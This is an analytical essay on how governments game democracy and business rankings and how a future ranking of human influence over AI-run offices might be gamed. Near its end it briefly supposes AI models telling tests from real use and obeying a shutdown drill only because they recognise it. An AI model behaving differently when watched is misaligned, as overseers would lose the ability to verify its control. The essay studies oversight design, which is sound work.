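By October 2026 India's Freedom House score had dropped to 62, with 31 points each for political rights and civil liberties. The columnist Aakar Patel, a former head of Amnesty International in India, calls these the lowest scores India has ever received. His *Democratic Decline* (2026), published that month, still rebuts a government statement from March 2021. In October 2026 the government was disputing criticism at the United Nations. It dismissed as "hearsay" a UN human rights expert's report that young Indians faced retaliation (Deccan Chronicle, *India Rejects UN Report on Youth Retaliation Claims*, 2026). Days later it objected to what it called unverified allegations against the world's largest democracy (Hindustan Times, *India opposes attempts to portray world's largest democracy negatively using unverified allegations*,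 2026). The wording resembles its complaints about the indices, but neither statement was a reply to Freedom House.

### China and the United States

The Chinese government went straight to proposing its own standard of democracy. In December 2021, days before a US-hosted summit of democracies to which China was not invited, it published a white paper describing its system as "whole-process people's democracy". It argued that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, based on what the government delivers as well as how it makes decisions. The foreign ministry followed with a report criticizing American democracy.

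India's position is harder to dismiss than China's. The Indian government accepts that competitive elections matter and disputes how well outsiders judge other aspects of democracy, so its claims can be checked against evidence. The Chinese government defines democracy in a way that leaves out competitive elections, the test on which it would do worst. Surveys do find high satisfaction with the government in China, but people who can't safely criticise their rulers or vote them out are poorly placed to judge them on behalf of outsiders.

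The United States became the most prominent case in 2026. V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline "Unprecedented"* (2026) reports that the country's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in one year and its rank from 20th to 51st. In September, International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) found nearly half of its 30 American indicators at their lowest since its data began in 1975, including judicial independence and freedom of the press. (International IDEA is an intergovernmental body based in Stockholm.)

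It is unclear whether the American government has answered either compiler directly. An official could contest V-Dem's method because its experts assess election indicators only in years with a national election, so the 2025 score carries older marks forward. Lindberg said before the 2026 midterms that the country would fall further if those marks declined too. That follows from how the score is calculated, but a critic could present it as prejudgement.

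Critics of the indices elsewhere also used the American aid cuts of 2025 in their arguments. Sanyal presented the collapse of USAID as the fall of a "Deep State" influence network, whereas in 2022 he had raised questions about sampling and transparency.

### Whether any score moved

| Measure of India | Around the start of the programme | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, out of 100 | 71 (2020 edition) | 62 (2026 edition) |
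| EIU, out of 10 | 6.90 (2019) | 6.91 (2021) |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index, 0 to 1 | 0.357 (2019) | 0.357 (2021) |
| Rule of Law Index, rank | 69th (2020) | 79th (2024) |
| World Press Freedom Index, rank | 142nd (2020) | 157th (2026) |

The 2026 press freedom rank comes from *Without Freedom, Does The Word ‘Independence’ Really Mean Much?* (Patel, 2026). The last two rows are ranks, so changes in other countries' scores may account for part of the fall.

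Nothing in the table suggests that the campaign raised a score. The EIU and V-Dem figures both dipped in 2020 and returned to their earlier level a year later, but the EIU explained the dip partly by India's handling of the pandemic and the recovery by the repeal of the farm laws. If the EIU is right, pressure from farmers did more to raise India's EIU score than the cabinet secretary's committee did.

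The campaign might still have kept some scores from falling further, which would be gaming if conditions had worsened. It would most likely have done this by affecting the experts rather than the compilers. V-Dem needs people in India who will say frankly whether the courts are independent. If enough of them decide it is too risky after seeing what happened to two well-known professors, the experts who remain may be more cautious or closer to the government. India's score would then rise without any official having persuaded V-Dem to change it. There is no sign of this in the figures up to 2021, and frightened experts might equally give the country lower ratings. V-Dem could check for this effect by comparing the ratings of experts who left with those of experts who stayed.

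## Designs that make rankings harder to game

V-Dem could compare the experts who left with those who stayed fairly easily, because it already estimates how strictly each expert grades. Doing Business had no comparable defence, and after it collapsed the World Bank built several new ones into its replacement, Business Ready. Every defence has drawbacks, and several are supported only by reasoning, because nobody seems to have compared how governments behave with and without them.

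### Anonymous coders and a model of how they grade

V-Dem usually asks five or more experts the same question about a country, such as how far the government intimidated its opponents at the last election. Each picks a grade, often from 0 to 4. V-Dem doesn't publish their names, so a government can't easily find out whom to bribe or threaten. But experts may use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 where another would give a 1.

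V-Dem also has experts grade short descriptions of imaginary countries to measure differences in their standards. Everyone who grades a description reads the same facts, so any difference between their grades comes from the graders. Some experts also grade a second real country, which helps V-Dem compare the standards of experts who would otherwise have no cases in common.

Suppose a strict and a lenient expert grade three imaginary countries and one real one.

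| | Imaginary country 1 | Imaginary country 2 | Imaginary country 3 | Real country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all V-Dem's experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | not graded |
| Strict expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a strict expert grades a real country 1 and her more lenient colleague grades it 3. A plain average gives (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If the strict expert resigns, perhaps because somebody threatened her, the average jumps to 3 although nothing in the country has improved. Their grades for imaginary countries show that she grades one point too low and her colleague one point too high. Correcting for this gives 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the score stays at 2 after she leaves, and only the uncertainty grows. If one corrected grade has a typical error of 0.6, the average of two has an error of 0.6 / √2 = 0.42, so her resignation widens the plausible range from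 1.6–2.4 to 1.4–2.6.

V-Dem's actual model uses probabilities instead of fixed corrections. In simplified form, the chance that an expert gives a country a grade above k is:

Φ(β × z − τₖ)

Here z is the country's true condition, which the model estimates, and τₖ is the expert's threshold for giving a grade above k. Strict experts have higher thresholds. β is how closely the expert's grades follow the true condition, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If z is 0.5 and β is 1, a strict expert with a threshold of 1 has a 31 percent chance of giving a grade above k, and a lenient expert with a threshold of 0 has a 69 percent chance.

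The model estimates all these values together from all the grades. An expert whose grades have little relation to the other experts' grades gets a β near zero and hardly affects the result. V-Dem publishes a range with each estimate, usually one that should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time.

This is a good defence against pressure on single experts. Bribing one of five experts to raise a grade by two points moves a plain average by 0.4, and it should move the model's estimate by less if the other four disagree. The defence fails if most of a country's experts are afraid. An expert can grade the imaginary countries honestly, because that carries no risk, and then grade her own country too generously. The model would then rate her as accurate. If four of the five do this, the honest one will look unreliable.

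India's campaign is the closest thing to a test of whether keeping experts anonymous works. It doesn't seem to have raised India's V-Dem score. The two professors who reported harassment sat on V-Dem's advisory board, whose members V-Dem names, which suggests that anonymity protects its other experts. The evidence is thin because outsiders would probably never hear about an anonymous expert whom officials had identified.

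Anonymity prevents outsiders from checking a country's panel, as Sanyal and Arora complained. V-Dem also re-estimates its scores every year when it adds new grades, so a country's past scores can shift slightly, and a government can present that as inconsistency.

### Asking firms and households

Surveys of firms and households are the main defence against reforms that exist only on paper. The World Justice Project, a non-profit, surveys households, local lawyers and other experts for its Rule of Law Index. The World Bank says the 2025 edition of its Business Ready report, still the latest in late November 2026, draws on surveys of about 570 firms per economy. It also relies on almost 5,000 experts, with three to five answering each of its 21 questionnaires in each economy.

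If the World Bank takes the middle answer from three experts, a minister would have to sway two of them. Swaying 570 firms is much harder, particularly when the Bank picks them at random.

The evidence that surveys of firms resist reforms made only on paper is stronger than the evidence for most other defences against gaming. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found little link between cuts in the time procedures legally take and the waits that firms reported. A government that cut legal days would therefore have gained points on Doing Business but, on average, little on a score based on reported waits.

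Business Ready reduces the reward for such cuts but does not remove it. The World Bank's *General Methodology* gives equal weight to the regulation, public services and efficiency scores, so written law makes up about a third of a topic's score. Even at that weight, a government facing the prices in the hypothetical index of access to documents would spend its money on law.

The surveys also don't cover business registration, the subject governments worked on hardest in the Doing Business years. Few managers have recently registered a company, and fewer have been through insolvency, so Business Ready relies on experts alone for both topics. A government could still seek credit for a one-day registration that exists mainly in what a few lawyers report.

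Surveys are expensive too. The Bank had to expand its programme from 15 surveys a year to about 60, and it still surveys each economy only every three years. The surveys behind the 2025 edition took place between December 2021 and March 2025, so a government that makes real reforms may wait years for credit. The surveys also leave out unregistered firms, which provide most of the jobs in many of the Bank's client countries. *Business Enabling Environment* (2022), the World Bank's design paper for the new index, calls surveying such firms prohibitively expensive.

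Small samples are another problem. If all 570 firms answer a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. Only firms that recently sought a permit can answer questions about permits, and with 100 answers the margin is about 10 points, so a government could gain or lose several places by chance.

### Data that outsiders can recompute

The World Bank promised to publish Business Ready's raw data, scores and calculations, according to Engineering News' *World Bank project to produce open-access investment climate reports for 180 countries*. The 2025 edition comes with data and code for reproducing its results. Outsiders can therefore detect arithmetic errors or a formula changed to suit one country.

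Outsiders could not have caught the changes to China's data by recalculating its rank, because the Doing Business team altered the figures before calculating the rank from them. They would have needed the original answers from lawyers and accountants and a record of every later change.

A serious drawback of publishing individual answers is that officials could work out who wrote them, since a small country may have only a handful of lawyers who know its insolvency law. A dated log of changes would be much safer because it could list each altered figure, its old and new values and the reason without naming any respondent. The Bank's auditors had to compile much the same list after the fact in 2020.

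Open data also improve the quality of complaints. V-Dem publishes a score for every item, so Sanyal and Arora could criticise its referendum measure and readers could check the criticism.

### Who may change a figure, and when

The Doing Business team leaders changed China's figures after a manager had approved the report for printing. Machen and colleagues found that the leaders had unlocked the data tables to do so. The World Bank seems to have recognised this weak point as soon as staff came forward. According to its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020), the Bank ordered a review of all changes made after the formal data check in the last five editions.

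Rankings are harder to game when written rules state who may change what and no changes are allowed after a fixed date. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) covers city-level studies but also sets out the rules for the global index, where only the person who gave an answer can change it. Experts nominated by governments fill in the same questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only to check those of private experts.

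The table compares the weaknesses that the lawyers and auditors found in Doing Business with the Bank's responses in Business Ready.

| Weakness in Doing Business | Response in Business Ready | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Team leaders changed figures after approval | Only the respondent can change an answer | Staff still decide how answers turn into points |
| Staff had few written rules to cite | A public manual, and a methodology handbook for each edition | The method is still changing from year to year |
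| The Bank sold advice on items it scored | A separate unit does city-level studies for governments | The two units share staff and data |
| A few experts supplied nearly all the data | Surveys of firms | Two topics still rely on experts alone |

Some of these responses would probably have helped in 2017. But China's extra credit for its law on secured loans depended on a judgement about what the law meant, and a manager determined to change a country's score can still look for parts of the scoring that depend on judgement.

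The strict rule also has a drawback. If an expert misreads a question and never replies to a follow-up, the mistake stays in the data. The city-level studies let staff correct an answer if they have hard evidence and a supervisor approves, which improves accuracy but leaves the studies more exposed to pressure.

The city-level studies also give governments more opportunity to interfere before publication. The government that requested a study may see the final report up to two weeks early, and the Bank's country office, whose job includes keeping good relations with that government, has to clear it. The manual refers staff who feel undue pressure to the Bank's ethics department. Djankov told his team he had connections in that department.

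A government can also try to influence an index before data collection begins, by lobbying over the method. When the World Bank consulted on the design of Business Ready, it received more than 2,000 comments, and about 30 percent of the input came from governments. Governments have every right to comment, and the Bank has put online the comments it had permission to publish. Readers can therefore check whether a government that allowed publication asked for a rule that suits it.

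The yearly changes in method bring back the problem Romer raised over Chile. The Bank warns that a difference between the 2024 and 2025 scores may reflect reforms, wider coverage or refinements to the method. It plans to finish this phase with the 2026 edition, which will cover 164 economies and is due by the end of the year.

In March 2023, Norman Loayza, the director in charge of the revamp, said its safeguards would prevent a repeat of the Doing Business scandal (Gold, 2023, *World Bank's scandal-hit 'Doing Business' seeks redemption with revamp*). No tampering has come to light in the first two editions of the new report. This is mildly reassuring at best, because staff reported the changes to China's data in Doing Business only after more than two and a half years.

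### Keeping scores away from loans and fees

Written rules work better if the people who apply them have nothing to gain from a country's score. MCC mostly achieves this by taking its figures from other organisations. But it can then score only what those organisations choose to measure, and governments can lobby them instead, as Liberia's did.

There is little direct evidence that using outside data reduces gaming. There is no proven case on record of a government getting a false MCC score by pressuring one of its data sources, but nobody has searched those organisations' files as thoroughly as the lawyers searched the World Bank's.

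The Bank can't protect Business Ready this way while it lends to the countries it scores. It can stop selling them advice on how to score better, as Alfaro and colleagues urged in 2021, but it has only partly done so. The Bank pays for and runs the global index itself, but the city-level studies are done on request, usually from a national government, and the client can pay for them through the same kind of advisory contract that Saudi Arabia had.

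A government that pays for a study of its own cities helps to choose the topics and cities. This is not the same as paying for a better global score, and the studies may be useful, but the unit that produces them and the unit that produces the global index can lend each other staff and money. Each unit also checks its data against the other's, and they prefer to use the same experts in a country's largest city. An error in the city study that favours the paying government could therefore seem to confirm the same error in the global index. A ban on shared staff and data would remove that risk, but the Bank would have to collect some data twice and would lose people who know both projects.

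The 2022 design paper also says that Bank projects should not adopt the indicators as narrow targets, but that the index should inform a substantial share of those projects, as Doing Business did. These aims conflict, because a project manager who needs a measurable result will find the score a convenient target.

Some critics think all this leaves the basic problem in place. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, asked whether the Bank could rid itself of the corruption that the lawyers had documented. In *What the BEEP* (2022) it criticized the new project's "indecent haste". The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank and the IMF, objected in *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) that the Bank had gone ahead without the independent evaluation that campaigners wanted. These objections point to a gap, since the Bank wrote the rules,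 applies them and investigates breaches, but they don't show that the new safeguards are weak.

One option is for an organization other than the World Bank to publish the index. In *Doing Business 2.0*, the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, proposes that a consortium of universities revive the Doing Business report. Unlike the Bank, universities have no loans or advisory contracts to protect. They would still need funders, and they would have to persuade thousands of lawyers to answer long questionnaires without the Bank's name on them. The institute is not neutral, because its own index of economic freedom used the Doing Business data.

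### Leaving out the overall rank

The Bank's most visible change was to replace the single overall rank with three scores for each economy and ten by topic. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank’s Doing Business Report* records that in March 2021 more than 350 civil society groups, trade unions and academics asked the Bank's board to end Doing Business, partly because they doubted that the rankings were robust. According to its design paper, Business Ready was meant to motivate reform "while avoiding hype surrounding economy-wide rankings".

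In theory, without a rank, a president can't promise to reach the top twenty, and a manager has no single number to push up before publication. But others soon supplied the ranks. When the first edition of Business Ready came out in 2024, Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reported that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots in the three categories. A trade magazine for companies choosing locations called the results "rankings" in its headline, *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*.

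Governments also announce rankings that the World Bank does not publish. In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' Anti-Red Tape Authority said that the country had placed 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). Anyone can work out this ranking by averaging the three scores, as the Bank does in some of its own charts.

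| The Philippines in Business Ready 2025 | Score | Place among 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 73.86 | 26th |
| Public services | 57.82 | 51st |
| Efficiency | 51.45 | 80th |
| Average of the three | 61.04 | 53rd |

The overall rank hides that the Philippines has good rules that work badly for firms. It also restores the incentive to improve rules only on paper. If the Philippines raised its regulation score by 3.6 points and changed nothing else, firms would notice no difference, but its average would rise by 1.2 points and it would pass Togo, Jordan, Mexico, Peru and Indonesia to rank 48th.

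Azerbaijan instead advertised its best topic. AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* gives the country's marks for regulation, public services and efficiency in financial services. Azerbaijan's score of 87.16 on this topic is the highest of all 101 economies, ahead of Armenia and the United Kingdom. It scored below average on market competition (45.28) and insolvency (36.09). With ten topics and three pillars, most governments can find a strong result to advertise, and 57 of the 101 economies are in the top fifth on at least one topic.

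Boasting about a real strength isn't gaming, and readers can check the claim. The bigger problem may be that dropping the overall rank reduces influence. According to the Fraser Institute, a Harvard study found that Doing Business accounted for 65 percent of media and public citations in its field. In the experiment by Kelley and colleagues, a single poor rank was enough to deter investors. A table of 13 scores for each country is unlikely to have the same effect on a busy investor or a prime minister.

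Some evidence suggests that a government can pay attention to its results without being ranked. In 2026 senior Ghanaian officials met business leaders and World Bank staff to discuss the country's results, including scores of 72 for financial services and 34 for market competition, MyJoyOnline reported. These scores are more useful to discuss than a place in a list. But the Bank took part in the meeting, and one discussion shows much less engagement than the dozens of reform committees that worked with the Doing Business data.

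Whether a compiler should publish a rank depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose ten governments reform when a rank is published, four of them only on paper, and four reform when it isn't, one of them only on paper. Publishing the rank produces six real reforms instead of three, so it is better for promoting reform. But 40 percent of the reported improvements are then false, compared with 25 percent without the rank, so an investor or donor who relies on the scores is better off without it. The World Bank wants Business Ready both to promote reform and to inform policy and research, and neither choice is best for both purposes.

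Publishing broad bands instead of exact ranks is a possible compromise. The World Bank already shades its tables by fifths, and the Philippines falls in the second fifth for regulation, the third for public services and the fourth for efficiency. If only bands were published, a government could not announce that it had climbed two places within one. Countries near the edge of a band would still have a strong reason to push for a higher score, as they do with Freedom House's three labels, but most countries would not be near an edge.

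Nobody knows how much influence the Bank gave up when it ended Doing Business in 2021. Governments that had been chasing the rank should have simplified fewer rules afterwards. But the Bank stopped collecting the data when it stopped publishing the rank, so the figures needed to check this don't exist for most countries.

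## What the record predicts for a ranking of human influence over AI-run systems

Governments could game the rankings of business rules, laws and elections because a score could rise while practice stayed the same. A ranking of how much influence people keep over offices, firms and markets in which AI does the work would have the same weakness. No organisation appears to have published one by December 2026, so this section can only make predictions from the record of earlier rankings.

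### What such a ranking would score

The concern behind such a ranking comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control slowly, without any AI system seeking power. Most warnings about AI instead describe a sudden takeover. States and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and markets need people to run them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and each of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, the government would have less reason to respond to its citizens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

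Elections and oversight boards could survive while people gradually lost real control over AI-run systems. A ranking that only recorded whether such institutions exist would therefore miss the loss it was meant to detect.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, offices would need people for longer. That would make a ranking less urgent, but would do little to change whether governments would game one.

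For an AI-run tax office, the ranking would have to score whether people can understand its decisions, change its aims and overrule it in a particular case. It would also have to specify which people, because a minister may have complete control over software that no taxpayer can challenge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand for effective human influence but does not specify how that influence is distributed. Without separate scores for officials and the public, a country whose autocrat controls the software would rank near the top.

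The closest thing to a method comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they propose three. All three rely on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power when any one member left. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

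Suppose three officials and two AI systems sit on a panel that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten, of which one consists only of people and none only of AI systems. If a third AI system replaces an official, there are still ten coalitions of three, but one now consists only of AI systems and none only of people, so the AI systems can outvote the officials.

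A list of members shows only formal power. If the three officials always vote as the AI systems advise, the original panel looks just as human as before. Moon and Boudreaux recognise a related problem they call agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisions on matters such as military force. An office could meet that minimum by including somebody who has no time to consider the decisions.

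Other researchers measure influence over a single person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the loss to somebody who takes advice from an AI system as:

loss = value she could have secured alone − value she can expect with the adviser

Both values are judged by the goals she started with. If she could have reached 10 alone and can expect 7 with the adviser, the loss is 3. The definition is clear, but an inspector could rarely observe what an office would have done without its AI system.

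### The argument for expecting gaming

The case for expecting governments and companies to game such a ranking has four premises:

1. A better score brings rewards.
2. The rated body controls much of the evidence.
3. Formal human oversight costs less than real influence.
4. The compiler depends on the rated body for data or money.

Scores will rise faster than human influence if governments are rewarded for high scores, control the evidence behind them, and have an easier way to raise them than giving people more influence. A compiler that depends on governments is less likely to notice the gap or to publish it.

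Nobody may care about the new ranking's score, in which case governments would have little reason to game it. Companies already seem fairly relaxed about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's score halved in a year and Mistral's fell by more than two thirds. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. The paper suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If the new ranking carried equally weak rewards, most governments would ignore it. The prediction that they would game it would apply once donors, courts or trading partners began to use the score, as donors did with MCC's scorecard.

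Outsiders can also collect some of the evidence. They can survey people who appealed against a decision, or send an office test applications, much as economists once posted misaddressed letters to 159 countries. These methods work well where the public deals with an office directly, but much less well for what happens inside, because only the office knows how long an official looked at a file or what the software had recommended.

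The premise that oversight is expensive holds for full review. If an office makes 100,000 decisions a year with AI, reviewing each for half an hour takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff at 1,650 hours a year. Approving each in ten seconds takes 278 hours, or about two months' work for one person. But the office could review a random 2 percent of cases for half an hour each, which would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's year. If the aim is to find patterns of error, real oversight may therefore cost much less than the premise suggests. Sampling doesn't directly help people whose cases fall in the other 98 percent, and it costs more once the office acts on what it finds.

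Finally, a compiler doesn't have to depend on the governments it rates. V-Dem scores countries without their governments' help. But most decisions inside an AI-run office, unlike elections, don't happen in public, so a compiler that refused a government's money could still need its records.

### Predictions and how to test them

The record suggests six ways governments would raise or defend their scores. Each prediction needs evidence that would count against it, or any behaviour could seem to confirm it.

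| Prediction | Sign that would confirm it | Sign that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules require a person's signature but leave no time for review | Officials approve hard cases as fast as easy ones | Review takes longer on hard cases, and offices hire reviewers as caseloads grow |
| Oversight boards almost never overrule the AI system | Boards approve decisions that independent reviewers find wrong | Boards catch most errors that testers plant |
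| Rated bodies choose friendly auditors | Auditors who publish no method approve offices that others fail | Offices rehire auditors who criticised them |
| Approval surveys replace tests of control | Governments cite satisfied users and publish no drills | Offices publish drills in which staff stop the system and do the work |
| Rated bodies press compilers before publication | Late changes mostly raise the scores of powerful or paying bodies | A public log shows late corrections in both directions, each with evidence |
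| Low scorers promote rival indices | The rival leaves out whatever lowered the score | The rival keeps the hard questions and still gives a low score |

Most of these have a close precedent. The signature without review is a reform on paper only, and the idle board resembles a courthouse without magistrates. Friendly auditors have a precedent in election observers, pressure before publication has one in Doing Business, and rival indices have one in India. Approval surveys have the weakest precedent, which is China's argument that citizens' satisfaction shows that a country is democratic.

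How often a board overrules an AI system is a poor test by itself. A board will overrule 0.4 percent of decisions if the system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the board catches a fifth of those errors, or if the system is wrong in 0.4 percent of cases and the board catches every error. A tester can tell the two boards apart by planting known errors. Out of 50, the weak board would catch about 10 and the good one nearly all.

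The drills follow a recommendation from Moon and Boudreaux that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. Public satisfaction doesn't measure this, because people may like a fast benefits office that nobody on its staff could run by hand.

### Whether human reviewers overrule automated decisions

Evidence from Polish job centres bears on the predictions about signatures and boards. From 2014 the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis. Nobody can say how many errors the clerks missed without knowing how often the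 system was wrong, but it was crude, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why they changed so few results.

Private health insurance offers a clearer case of a signature without review. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment and took place after patients had received treatment.

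Contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk in reports of child neglect and staff decide which to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that when a fault made the software show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, although overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the software, which the Cigna doctors had no time to do.

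Review doesn't have to be nominal, but reviewers seem to need time, their own source of information and a supervisor who accepts disagreement. We can't tell from three cases how often offices provide all of these, and the Polish and American examples became known because they went badly.

Research on individuals suggests that habit may also weaken review. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority. Some seemed to use its complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the study couldn't establish why. It covers private choices, and an official with a legal duty to check may behave differently.

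A survey described in *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to office work but much weaker evidence. Daily AI users reported the most confidence after a brief review and the most deference to AI output, possibly because people who already trusted the tools used them more often.

### What AI company scorecards show so far

The nearest published rankings score AI companies, and they cover safety practices or openness rather than human influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), compiled by an American non-profit, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts awarded the grades, using public evidence and companies' answers to a survey. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (OpenAI's average of 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+,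 so the table gives it a C, although the text says C+.)

Both indices give some credit for formal steps. In the Safety Index, five of the ten indicators on information sharing record whether a company signed, endorsed or submitted something, including whether it answered the institute's own survey. These five would supply a twelfth of the overall score if the experts had weighted all ten equally, but each expert chose the weights. The transparency index has an indicator for whether the developer has a body that reviews core issues before releasing a model. A board that has never stopped a release could satisfy it. That is reasonable for an index of disclosure, but a ranking of human influence that copied the indicator would reward boards that do nothing.

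Neither index counts how often such a body has overruled anyone, so neither tests the prediction about boards. But the experts found reasons to doubt the boards' power. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The evidence on friendly auditors is also incomplete. According to the institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Payment could influence a tester, but the institute gives no example of a company buying a favourable result. Since 2026 its survey has sensibly asked about outside testers' financial ties.

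The experts judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, and marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Expert judgement can therefore reduce the credit companies get for rules they don't follow, provided the practice becomes public. Otherwise, the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation.

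*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a document staying in place while its content weakens. Zhu collected the public versions of the safety frameworks in which twelve AI developers promise to test for dangerous abilities and act on the results, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the traced changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and they did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

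An index that checked only whether a company had a framework would have recorded no change. The figures need some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the texts independently of Zhu. Repeated runs of the model agreed closely, but they could share a mistake. Zhu also can't tell whether the companies meant to hide the weaker promises or simply wrote incomplete summaries.

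Nothing in either index shows improper pressure before publication. The transparency index's compilers deliberately show companies their scores and invite replies. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the compilers scored considerably higher, but in a measure of disclosure, a higher score gained this way can reflect a real improvement. The ranking also made companies more open. In 2024 every company returning from 2023 published something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

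The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall overstates how much less companies disclosed, because Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less; AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some companies also respond to scorecards by declining to take part, which few people would have expected from the record of governments. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and for six of the 13 they had to collect the information themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that three of seven companies answered the Safety Index survey in July 2025. In 2026 five of nine did. xAI had answered before but stopped, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers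 may explain part of its fall, but the experts also criticised its chatbot's generation of sexual images and its lack of a meaningful safety team.

Compilers can test products themselves instead of depending on companies' answers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker that compares how leading models behave when they act on their own. This works for models that anybody can use, but a compiler would need permission to run the same tests on a system inside a tax office.

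### Where the comparison with governance rankings weakens

The record of governance rankings may lead us to underestimate the evidence available for this one. Doing Business had to ask lawyers how long a procedure took, but software can log when an official opened a file, how long it stayed open, what the system recommended and whether the official changed it. With such logs, a compiler could detect a 1.2-second review. The compiler could also check who was on duty and whether reviewers slow down when a case is unusual.

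The rated office would still keep the logs, so it could edit them before handing them over. Zhu's method could be a partial defence. He stored a fingerprint of each document, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the text does. An office could send the compiler such a code for each day's log, and the compiler could later check that the log still matched. But if screen time counted towards the ranking, officials would have a reason to leave files open while they did something else. The codes wouldn't prevent that, so planted errors would still be the better test.

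Unofficial use of AI could make a government's score too high even if the government did nothing to raise it, which would be measurement error rather than gaming. Suppose an office's logs show that people decided 60 percent of its cases without the official AI system. If officials quietly copied an answer from a private chatbot in a third of those cases, people really decided only 40 percent. A ban on private chatbots might make the error worse by giving staff more reason to hide their use. Anonymous surveys could give a rough estimate of that use if officials trusted that their answers were anonymous.

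Unlike roads, AI systems could also behave differently during a test. Advanced AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Recognising a test may not make a model behave better, but an inspector can't easily rule that out.

An office could score well on a drill in which staff order an AI system to stop, yet still lack control, if the system recognised the drill and obeyed only for that reason. The office would not have cheated, and the ranking's compiler would find nothing wrong with its records. Unannounced interruptions of real work would be harder for the system to recognise as tests, though an office can't safely interrupt everything it runs.
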